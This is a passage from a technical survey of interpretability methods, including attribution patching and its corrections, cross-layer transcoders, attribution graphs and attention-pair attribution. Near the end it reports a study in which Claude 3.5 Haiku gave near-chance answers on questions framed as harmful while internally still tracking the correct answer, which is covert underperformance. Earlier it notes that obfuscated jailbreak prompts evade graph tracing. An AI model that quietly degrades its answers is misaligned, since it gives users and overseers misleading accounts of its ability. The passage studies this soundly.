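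Some of their other measurements complicate this conclusion. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it just after, and the rest of the network is the same in both cases. But in Pythia-410M, the estimate's median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, and the figures for the larger Pythia-2.8B were similar. So for MLP neurons, much of the error seems to come from the activation function itself. The downstream explanation is more convincing for attention heads, whose outputs enter the residual stream linearly.

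The second-order term yields a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

This score is the size of the missing second-order term relative to the estimate. In the a² example it is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, which matches the actual error of 1 on an estimate of 2. A score near 0 means curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. When the estimate is exactly zero, as in the saturated example, Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity.

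The corrected estimate is Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ. Computing it does not require the whole Hessian, which would be enormous, because differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ directly. This takes nearly three times as long as plain attribution patching. If the change is large, splitting it into K smaller steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

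Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a procedure they call screen, flag and fix:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag the components whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Apply the correction to those components only.

The correction was tested on models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

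| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The best result at the larger scale is on Llama-3.1-8B, where five steps cut the IOI error by 82%. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error, because the activations change too much for one quadratic approximation to be accurate. The correction barely helps on factual completion in any model of this size.

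Curvature may not explain the remaining error. With enough steps, integrating the gradient along one head's own path should recover the true effect exactly. But on Pythia-410M, this method's error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, which suggests another cause, such as a mismatch between what the estimate and the reference measurement capture.

The correction changes the sizes of effects more than their order. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the overall ranking of heads agreed with the true one about equally well before and after the correction. However, plain attribution patching found 19 of the true top 20 heads, and the corrected version found all 20. The missed head, 4.11, has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.77, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.40 and its rank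 to 12th.

Flagging saves compute only if the fix takes more compute than the one-step correction, as the five-step version or a direct patch does. The reliability score uses the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so computing the score already gives that correction. Flagging also raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

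Zhang and Wang also describe computing the corrections for all components together, in two backward passes. Each component's correction then includes its interactions with the others. For example, suppose M = ab, and a and b both change from 1 to 2. Patching a alone increases M by 1, which the gradient estimates exactly. The joint calculation would add a correction of ½ to that estimate because b changes too. Computing a separate product for each component avoids this, but it takes one forward pass and two backward passes per component, whereas patching the component takes only one forward pass.

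### Repairs for particular operations

Other methods still use a single backward pass, or close to it, but change how gradients flow through the operations that distort them. AtP*, the earliest of these, addresses two reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. One is that attention can saturate. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to a query or key has almost no effect, even though swapping the whole query or key might redirect the head. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query and key, and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

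The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a component's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect is −4, the total is 1, and a 25% error in the indirect effect can make the estimate zero. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. This requires a backward pass for every layer.

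Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a form of self-repair inside the softmax of an attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Suppressing one moves the weight to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient for the attention score aⱼ (the number that goes into the softmax) shows why:

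∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here sₖ is the attention weight on token k, and gₖ is the effect on the output of raising that weight. If the tokens with substantial weight all have the same g, the differences vanish and every score looks unimportant.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that tokens with different information enter the sum. It also holds the normalisation scale constant and halves gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. They illustrate the halving with a query of 4x and a key of 5x. At x = 3 the product is 180, so setting x to zero changes it by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because x contributes once through the query and once through the key.

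GIM is designed to predict what happens when several components change together, so direct patching of single components is not quite the right test for it. On that test, Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching for the top five components on 12 of 13 tasks. However, Edin and colleagues report leading results for GIM on a benchmark of whole circuits. In a separate comparison over attention heads in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, compared with 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for the one-step correction.

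RelP replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it. The rules treat attention weights and normalisation scales as constants and each activation function as a fixed multiplier, and they split products evenly between their factors. RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with direct patching on 100 IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with direct patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

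RelP holds attention weights constant, so when used to trace upstream it misses a component's effect on where later heads attend. For example, it leaves out how the S-Inhibition Heads redirect the Name Movers' attention. RelP is therefore better suited to studying what a component writes than what directs attention.

### From estimates to measurements

A gradient ranking is most useful as a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching each component on the list directly, starting from the top, to remove false positives. To look for false negatives, they patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to bound the size of any missed effect. For edges, Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the much smaller graph that remains.

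Directly patching some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that the errors of many components have the same sign on a given prompt. They patch a small sample that spans low and high estimates, add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, and use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 direct patches per layer, this lowered the average error for MLP neurons by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma, both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

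Reusing errors from earlier prompts is riskier. It cut the error in estimates of a component's average effect over many prompts by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The amount of direct patching needed also varies widely between tasks. To reduce the average error in a layer of Gemma-2-9B to 1% by patching alone, Zhang and colleagues needed 32 patches for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual completion.

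Researchers should use direct patching to check any conclusion that depends on the size or sign of an effect, or on a component having no effect. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that estimates ran opposite to the measured effects in three of five training runs of a small model. Scores can also change with the choice of prompts. There is little reason to estimate effects for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, since patching every head takes only 144 forward passes per prompt. Even a perfect estimate would have the same problems with OR gates and backups as patching one component at a time.

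## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Attribution patching is inexact because a change has to pass through MLPs, attention and normalisation to reach the output, and none of these is linear. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by rewriting a model's computation on a single prompt as a network in which contributions add up exactly. The network's components are learned features instead of heads or neurons. The resulting attribution graph shows how the features active on that prompt combine to produce later features and the output.

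### Training a cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It has far more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has a set of features for every layer. Each feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

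The encoder computes the feature activations at layer i:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = JumpReLU(W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream that the MLP reads, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. The decoder then estimates the MLP's output m⁽ⁱ⁾ by adding up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

m̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = Σₖ W_dec(k→i) z⁽ᵏ⁾, for all k ≤ i

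Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the sum of two losses, while the language model itself stays fixed:

reconstruction loss = Σᵢ ‖m̂⁽ⁱ⁾ − m⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σᵢ Σⱼ tanh(c · ‖dᵢⱼ‖ · zᵢⱼ)

The reconstruction loss penalises differences from the real MLP outputs, and the sparsity loss penalises every active feature. In the sparsity loss, zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j in layer i, dᵢⱼ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants chosen by the researcher. Since tanh levels off at 1, each feature adds at most λ to the loss, which is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. Multiplying the activation by the length of dᵢⱼ prevents training from lowering the loss by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

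The team's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

### Swapping out the MLPs

Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Attention works as before, but every MLP output is now a sum of feature contributions. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors build up because a small mistake in one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

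To stay closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT's features.
3. At every layer and token position, add back the reconstruction error, m⁽ⁱ⁾ − m̂⁽ⁱ⁾, as a constant.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

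On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model. This match is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the added errors would supply every MLP output in full. Coverage scores are more informative because they measure how much of the computation goes through the errors.

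### Computing the edges

The graph has four types of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the reconstruction errors, and the output logits. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = zₛ · w(s → t)

where zₛ is the source's activation and w is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads, whose OV circuits are linear once their patterns are frozen.

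Suppose the source feature is at the word "Digital" with an activation of 5, and the target feature is at the last token. Because they are at different positions, only routes through attention heads can connect them. One head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Digital". After its OV matrix transforms the source's decoder vector, the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector is 1.5. For a second head, the figures are 0.2 and −0.5. The virtual weight is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.8, so the edge weight is 5 × 0.8 = 4. On another prompt, the heads might attend elsewhere, which would change the virtual weight between the same two features.

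Nobody has to list the routes one by one, because a single backward pass covers all of them for a given target:

1. Insert the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads from the residual stream.
2. Propagate it back to the input, treating the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants.
3. At each earlier node, take the dot product of the gradient with what that node wrote. For a feature, this is its activation times its decoder vector, summed over the layers it writes to before the target.

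Repeating this for every feature and output gives the full graph. Treating the MLP outputs as constants limits each edge to a direct effect, so an effect that passes through a third feature appears as a path of two edges. A token's logit has no encoder vector, so its pass starts from the vector the model uses to score that token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, so a node that raises every logit equally gets no attribution.

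The total input to any feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

hₜ = Σₛ edge(s → t)

The function here is linear, unlike in attribution patching, so using its gradient introduces no error. The sum is exact for a feature's input, before JumpReLU determines whether the feature is active.

The graph is also exact only inside the local replacement model. Changing a "Digital" feature in the original model could change the attention patterns, normalisation and reconstruction errors, all of which the graph holds constant. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by perturbing features in that model.

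Most of this calculation comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). That paper used a separate transcoder for each layer and built its graph by repeatedly extending the strongest paths by one step.

### Influence and pruning

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph down by ranking nodes according to their influence on the output through all paths. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total going into the same target. The results form a matrix A, in which each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from another. A² then gives the shares that arrive by two-step paths, A³ by three-step paths, and so on. Total influence is

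B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

For example, suppose the output receives +3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. F gets half its input from the word "Digital" and half from an error node, while G gets all its input from "Digital".

| Node | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
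| F | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| G | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| "Digital" | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 | 0.625 |
| Error node | 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.375 |

G has a positive influence score even though it lowers the output. Using absolute values means the graph keeps features that suppress the output. However, influence then measures how involved a node is regardless of the direction of its effect, so two large contributions that cancel each other will both look important.

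Pruning first keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. The table shows their results at different node thresholds for one prompt, which uses another invented acronym. The completeness score is the influence-weighted share of node inputs that comes from neither error nodes nor pruned nodes.

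| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Training and pruning both make the graph sparser, so a researcher has to decide how much of the sparsity should come from each. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

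Longer prompts have more active features and need more backward passes. Researchers can save time by starting at the output and computing inputs only for the most influential nodes found so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the search to 7,500 features per graph.

### Reading the graph: an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model could not have memorized its acronym. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so one graph covers all three letters.

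A person has to work out what each feature in the graph represents, mainly from the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. Features in early layers often respond to one word, and features in late layers often promote one word. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

Many features also play nearly the same role. Three of the features active at "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts or capitalisations. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers therefore merged them into a supernode, a group they treat as one unit.

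After this grouping, the graph has three main paths:

- **Digital:** features for the word activate features that promote a D in the first place of the completion.
- **Analytics:** features for the word activate a feature that promotes an A in the second place. This leads to a "say DA_" group, which also depends on "Digital".
- **Group:** features for the word activate features that promote a G in the last place.

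The paths meet at features that raise the logit of "DAG" as a whole. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where the letter features are. A direct edge also connects each word to the output through attention heads alone. Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there. In the original model, suppressing the features for each word weakened the corresponding letter features.

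"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph does not explain because the attention patterns are frozen.

The three-path account is much simpler than the graph it summarizes, and it depends on human choices about labels, groups and what to leave out. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check the labels, because they can run the model on every two-digit problem and see exactly which ones activate a feature. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer concepts, such as the many varieties of refusal.

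Groups can include features that fit only loosely. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The final diagrams also omit features that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as one that detects that the prompt is a maths problem. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, so a pruned graph's completeness score does not apply to the diagram drawn from it.

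Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method to reduce the manual work.

### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's MLP output, but the resulting graph can differ considerably. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, all of which the CLT reduces to features in layer 1.

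Such chains can arise because the residual stream of many models grows rapidly from layer to layer. Normalisation then shrinks older information relative to newer information, so the model has to keep rewriting the older information to preserve it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time, while a single CLT feature can write to all later layers.

Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to have a missing step, which can end the trace. If a transcoder had a 95% chance of capturing each step, it would capture all seven only about 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues report that in tests on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CLTs generally captured more of the computation than per-layer transcoders, even with equal numbers of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic.

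However, a CLT can also remove steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph, the "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way, the CLT reaches the right answer through a different mechanism from the model's.

The sparsity loss encourages such shortcuts. Suppose a feature's decoder vector for one layer has length 3, and the model must also write a vector of length 4 to a later layer. If the same feature writes both, its joined decoder has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Two separate features would have decoder lengths of 3 and 4, totalling 7, and the loss would penalise two active features instead of one. Training therefore favours an early feature that writes the later result directly, whether or not the model computes it in stages.

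*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) confirmed the problem in a small model that computes a logical formula in known stages. CLTs could match the model's behaviour with a sum of one-step paths that hid the intermediate stages. In real language models, the two types of transcoder sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Per-layer graphs aren't necessarily correct either, since they also describe a replacement model, and in perturbation tests the two types predicted the direction of effects about equally well. But a CLT graph alone is weak evidence for a conclusion that depends on the number or order of intermediate steps.

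### Open tools and other kinds of model

Anthropic did not release its own code for computing the graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides an open version that accepts either type of transcoder. It can trace back from any function of the logits, including the difference between two answers' logits, which is similar to the contrastive measures used in patching. By default, it traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. When Gemma-2-2B was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tool recovered a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin", as Anthropic had found in its own models.

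The circuit-tracer library needs transcoders that have already been trained. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The software divides the features among several processors and compresses the stored activations. It passes the trained CLT to circuit-tracer, so the attribution method stays the same.

Images require more changes. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, which converts an image into 256 visual tokens and processes them together with text. Their graphs include these tokens as inputs. They trained per-layer transcoders that keep only the 48 largest activations, which removes the need for a sparsity loss. A feature that is active on a visual token has no word to help label it, so they traced attention back through the image encoder to map the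 image regions that each token draws on. Human experts then assembled the circuits.

Image-generating diffusion models take noisy image patches and the words of the prompt as inputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that running a backward pass for every feature was infeasible in these models, so it alternates between expanding the graph and pruning it. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applied CLTs to models of protein sequences.

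These methods mostly replace MLPs with learned features and leave attention frozen. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, has since added graphs that also replace attention layers and trace what determines where the model attends.

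## What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph holds reconstruction errors and attention patterns constant, and leaves out features that were inactive on the prompt. If the reason for an output lies in any of these, tracing backwards will not find it. Two standard scores measure how much is missing because of the errors, but neither covers attention or inactive features.

### Error nodes

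An error node feeds into later nodes, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much influence comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt and passes only through features. The completeness score is more lenient because it penalizes each node only for the errors that feed directly into it.

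Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from a feature F and 40% from an error node. F gets 70% of its input from the prompt and 30% from another error node. Only one path avoids errors, the one from the prompt through F to the output:

replacement score = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The completeness score averages the error-free share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence, which is 1 for the output itself and 0.6 for F:

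completeness score = (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.64

The completeness score counts all of the output's input from F as explained, even though part of F is itself unexplained. The gap between the completeness and replacement scores therefore grows with path length. If every node gets a fifth of its input from errors, the completeness score is 0.8 at any path length, but the replacement score is 0.64 for two-step paths and 0.41 for four-step paths.

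On one example prompt for the 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. The completeness scores, which measure the share of explained input at each node, were nearly the same. Much of the difference in replacement scores is probably due to per-layer graphs tending to have longer paths, on which errors compound.

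Newer CLTs have somewhat higher scores. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base.

Zhuo and colleagues also measured the error in each layer. When they allowed ten active features in each of the model's 36 layers, the CLT left about 5% to 12% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then fixed only the total at 360 active features per token and let training divide them among the layers. Layer 16 got about 14 features and the last layer fewer than one. This raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, but lowered the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by less than two percentage points.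 The largest errors are therefore still in the middle of the network, where features tend to be most abstract.

Both scores depend on more than accuracy. Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the largest reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths around the error nodes. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores also rose with prompt length as conversations grew from two turns to six, and the reason remains unclear. Scores are therefore hard to compare across prompts or levels of sparsity.

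Pruning adds a second loss because removed nodes also count as errors. On the second acronym prompt, the default setting left 0.30 of the node inputs unexplained. A 236-node graph of the same prompt had a completeness score of 0.87, which leaves 0.13 unexplained, so pruning accounted for at least 0.17 of the 0.30. Restoring nodes can recover that part, but not what the transcoder missed.

An average score can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model, in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for an office macro that steals passwords. The model refused, and refusal features were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT's training data probably included little text like this. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text,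 so the method may work worst on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain.

A larger CLT reduces the errors, with diminishing returns, but it also divides the computation among more and narrower features, which a person then has to group by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became less general as the CLT grew.

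### Frozen attention

Even a graph with a replacement score of 1 could miss the main step. Both scores count an edge that passes through an attention head as fully explained, although the graph doesn't show why the head attended where it did. The choice of test prompts can make this gap less visible. Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts whose next token had already appeared in the text, to avoid tokens that were trivial to predict. This excludes simple copying, where most of the computation is choosing what to attend to.

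Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features to the output and to features that promote "Sally". These edges show that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word instead of another. In a simple induction circuit, an attention head would attend to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods could find this step, so their graph is arguably worse than those methods in this respect.

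The same problem arises when the model is asked whether World War II ended in 1776 (A), 1945 (B) or 1865 (C). The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Inspecting the model by hand, the researchers found three features that are active on correct options and affect the answer when perturbed. They could only guess how attention used these features.

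### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two residual streams: one at the query position, which does the attending, and one at the key position, which it may attend to. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

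score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, bⱼ and gⱼ are the same for feature j at the key position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs, so the researchers rank them by size and examine the largest.

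They also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. When two transcoder features are several layers apart, information can take many routes between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses three attention layers can go through one of the heads or bypass them all at each layer. That gives 13³ = 2,197 routes, without counting the token positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans a single layer, and they can split its attention part into one contribution per head, which they call a head loading.

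The drawback is that these graphs no longer treat MLPs as linear, so edges through an MLP may be accurate only for inputs very close to the prompt in question. As alternatives, Kamath and colleagues tried learned replacements for attention layers and sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. With both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

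For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered both halves of the mechanism. Some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", because a query feature for first names interacts with a key feature for titles that precede names. "Sally" then carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The researchers tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature only from the keys of selected heads, which made up 3% to 10% of the heads in the model. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that some heads normally compensate for others.

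On the multiple-choice question, the important heads match a key feature for correct answers with a query feature that is active when the model needs to pick an option. Part of the attention score comes from a constant on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Shifting the correct-answer features from one option to another confirmed the mechanism. The correct-answer feature on "1945" depends partly on information from the question, but how that information reached it could not be traced because of error nodes.

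In another case, the model's answer depended on which attention heads carried the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Similar "banana" features fed both answers, through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads flipped the answer to "No". An ordinary attribution graph adds up the contributions of all heads, so it could not have shown that the two answers relied on different ones.

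The method explains attention scores, but how much attention a position gets depends on the scores of all the positions the head can attend to. If there are only two, a position with a score of 5 gets more than 99% of the attention when the other's score is 0, but only half when the other's score is also 5. Explaining why a head attended to one word can therefore require explaining why it did not attend to the others, and researchers still have to look for those cases by hand. Many models also add word-order information inside the attention layer, where the residual-stream features do not capture it.

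An explanation from one prompt may not describe what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the answer-selection head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The head seems to do something broader, marking earlier content as relevant and copying it when needed, but they could not state this precisely enough to test it. Another head links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. Attributions on single examples suggested that it covers every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

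### Why a model withheld correct answers

A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used these tools on a behaviour that earlier graphs could not have explained. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The model still appeared to distinguish the right answer, since the correct-answer feature was more active on the right option in 93% of cases. But the heads that select answers no longer attended reliably to that option and gave the two options similar attention. The failure therefore seems to occur in these heads, rather than in a later layer that reverses a correct choice. Accuracy close to chance fits this account, because a consistent switch to the wrong answer would have brought accuracy close to zero.

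Interactions between feature pairs suggested a cause. A query feature that the researchers labelled "refuse and redirect" interacted negatively with key features that detect harm, which lowered attention to the correct option. In one typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. The refusal feature's interaction with the correct-answer feature was negligible.

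Pushing the refusal feature below its normal activation restored accuracy to 93%. Changing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is much stronger evidence that the feature acts through attention, since the first intervention could also have worked through MLPs.

The role of harm detection is less certain. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may depend on several features across many layers. The refusal feature also interacts with reconstruction errors, so the features may not capture the whole mechanism.

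### Replacing or simplifying attention

Another approach replaces attention with learned parts, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which breaks an attention layer into many units that are rarely active. Combined with transcoders in a two-layer model, Lorsa produced a clear graph of an induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show much else. The research group OpenMOSS has since applied the combination to Qwen3-1.7B. In its graphs on Neuronpedia, each attention node lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attends.

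A dictionary trained to reproduce queries and keys in full uses much of its capacity on differences that barely affect the attention pattern. If one position has a score of 10, it hardly matters whether another has a score of −5 or −10, because the softmax gives it practically no weight either way. An early project, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, proposed reconstructing only the dimensions that most affect the pattern.

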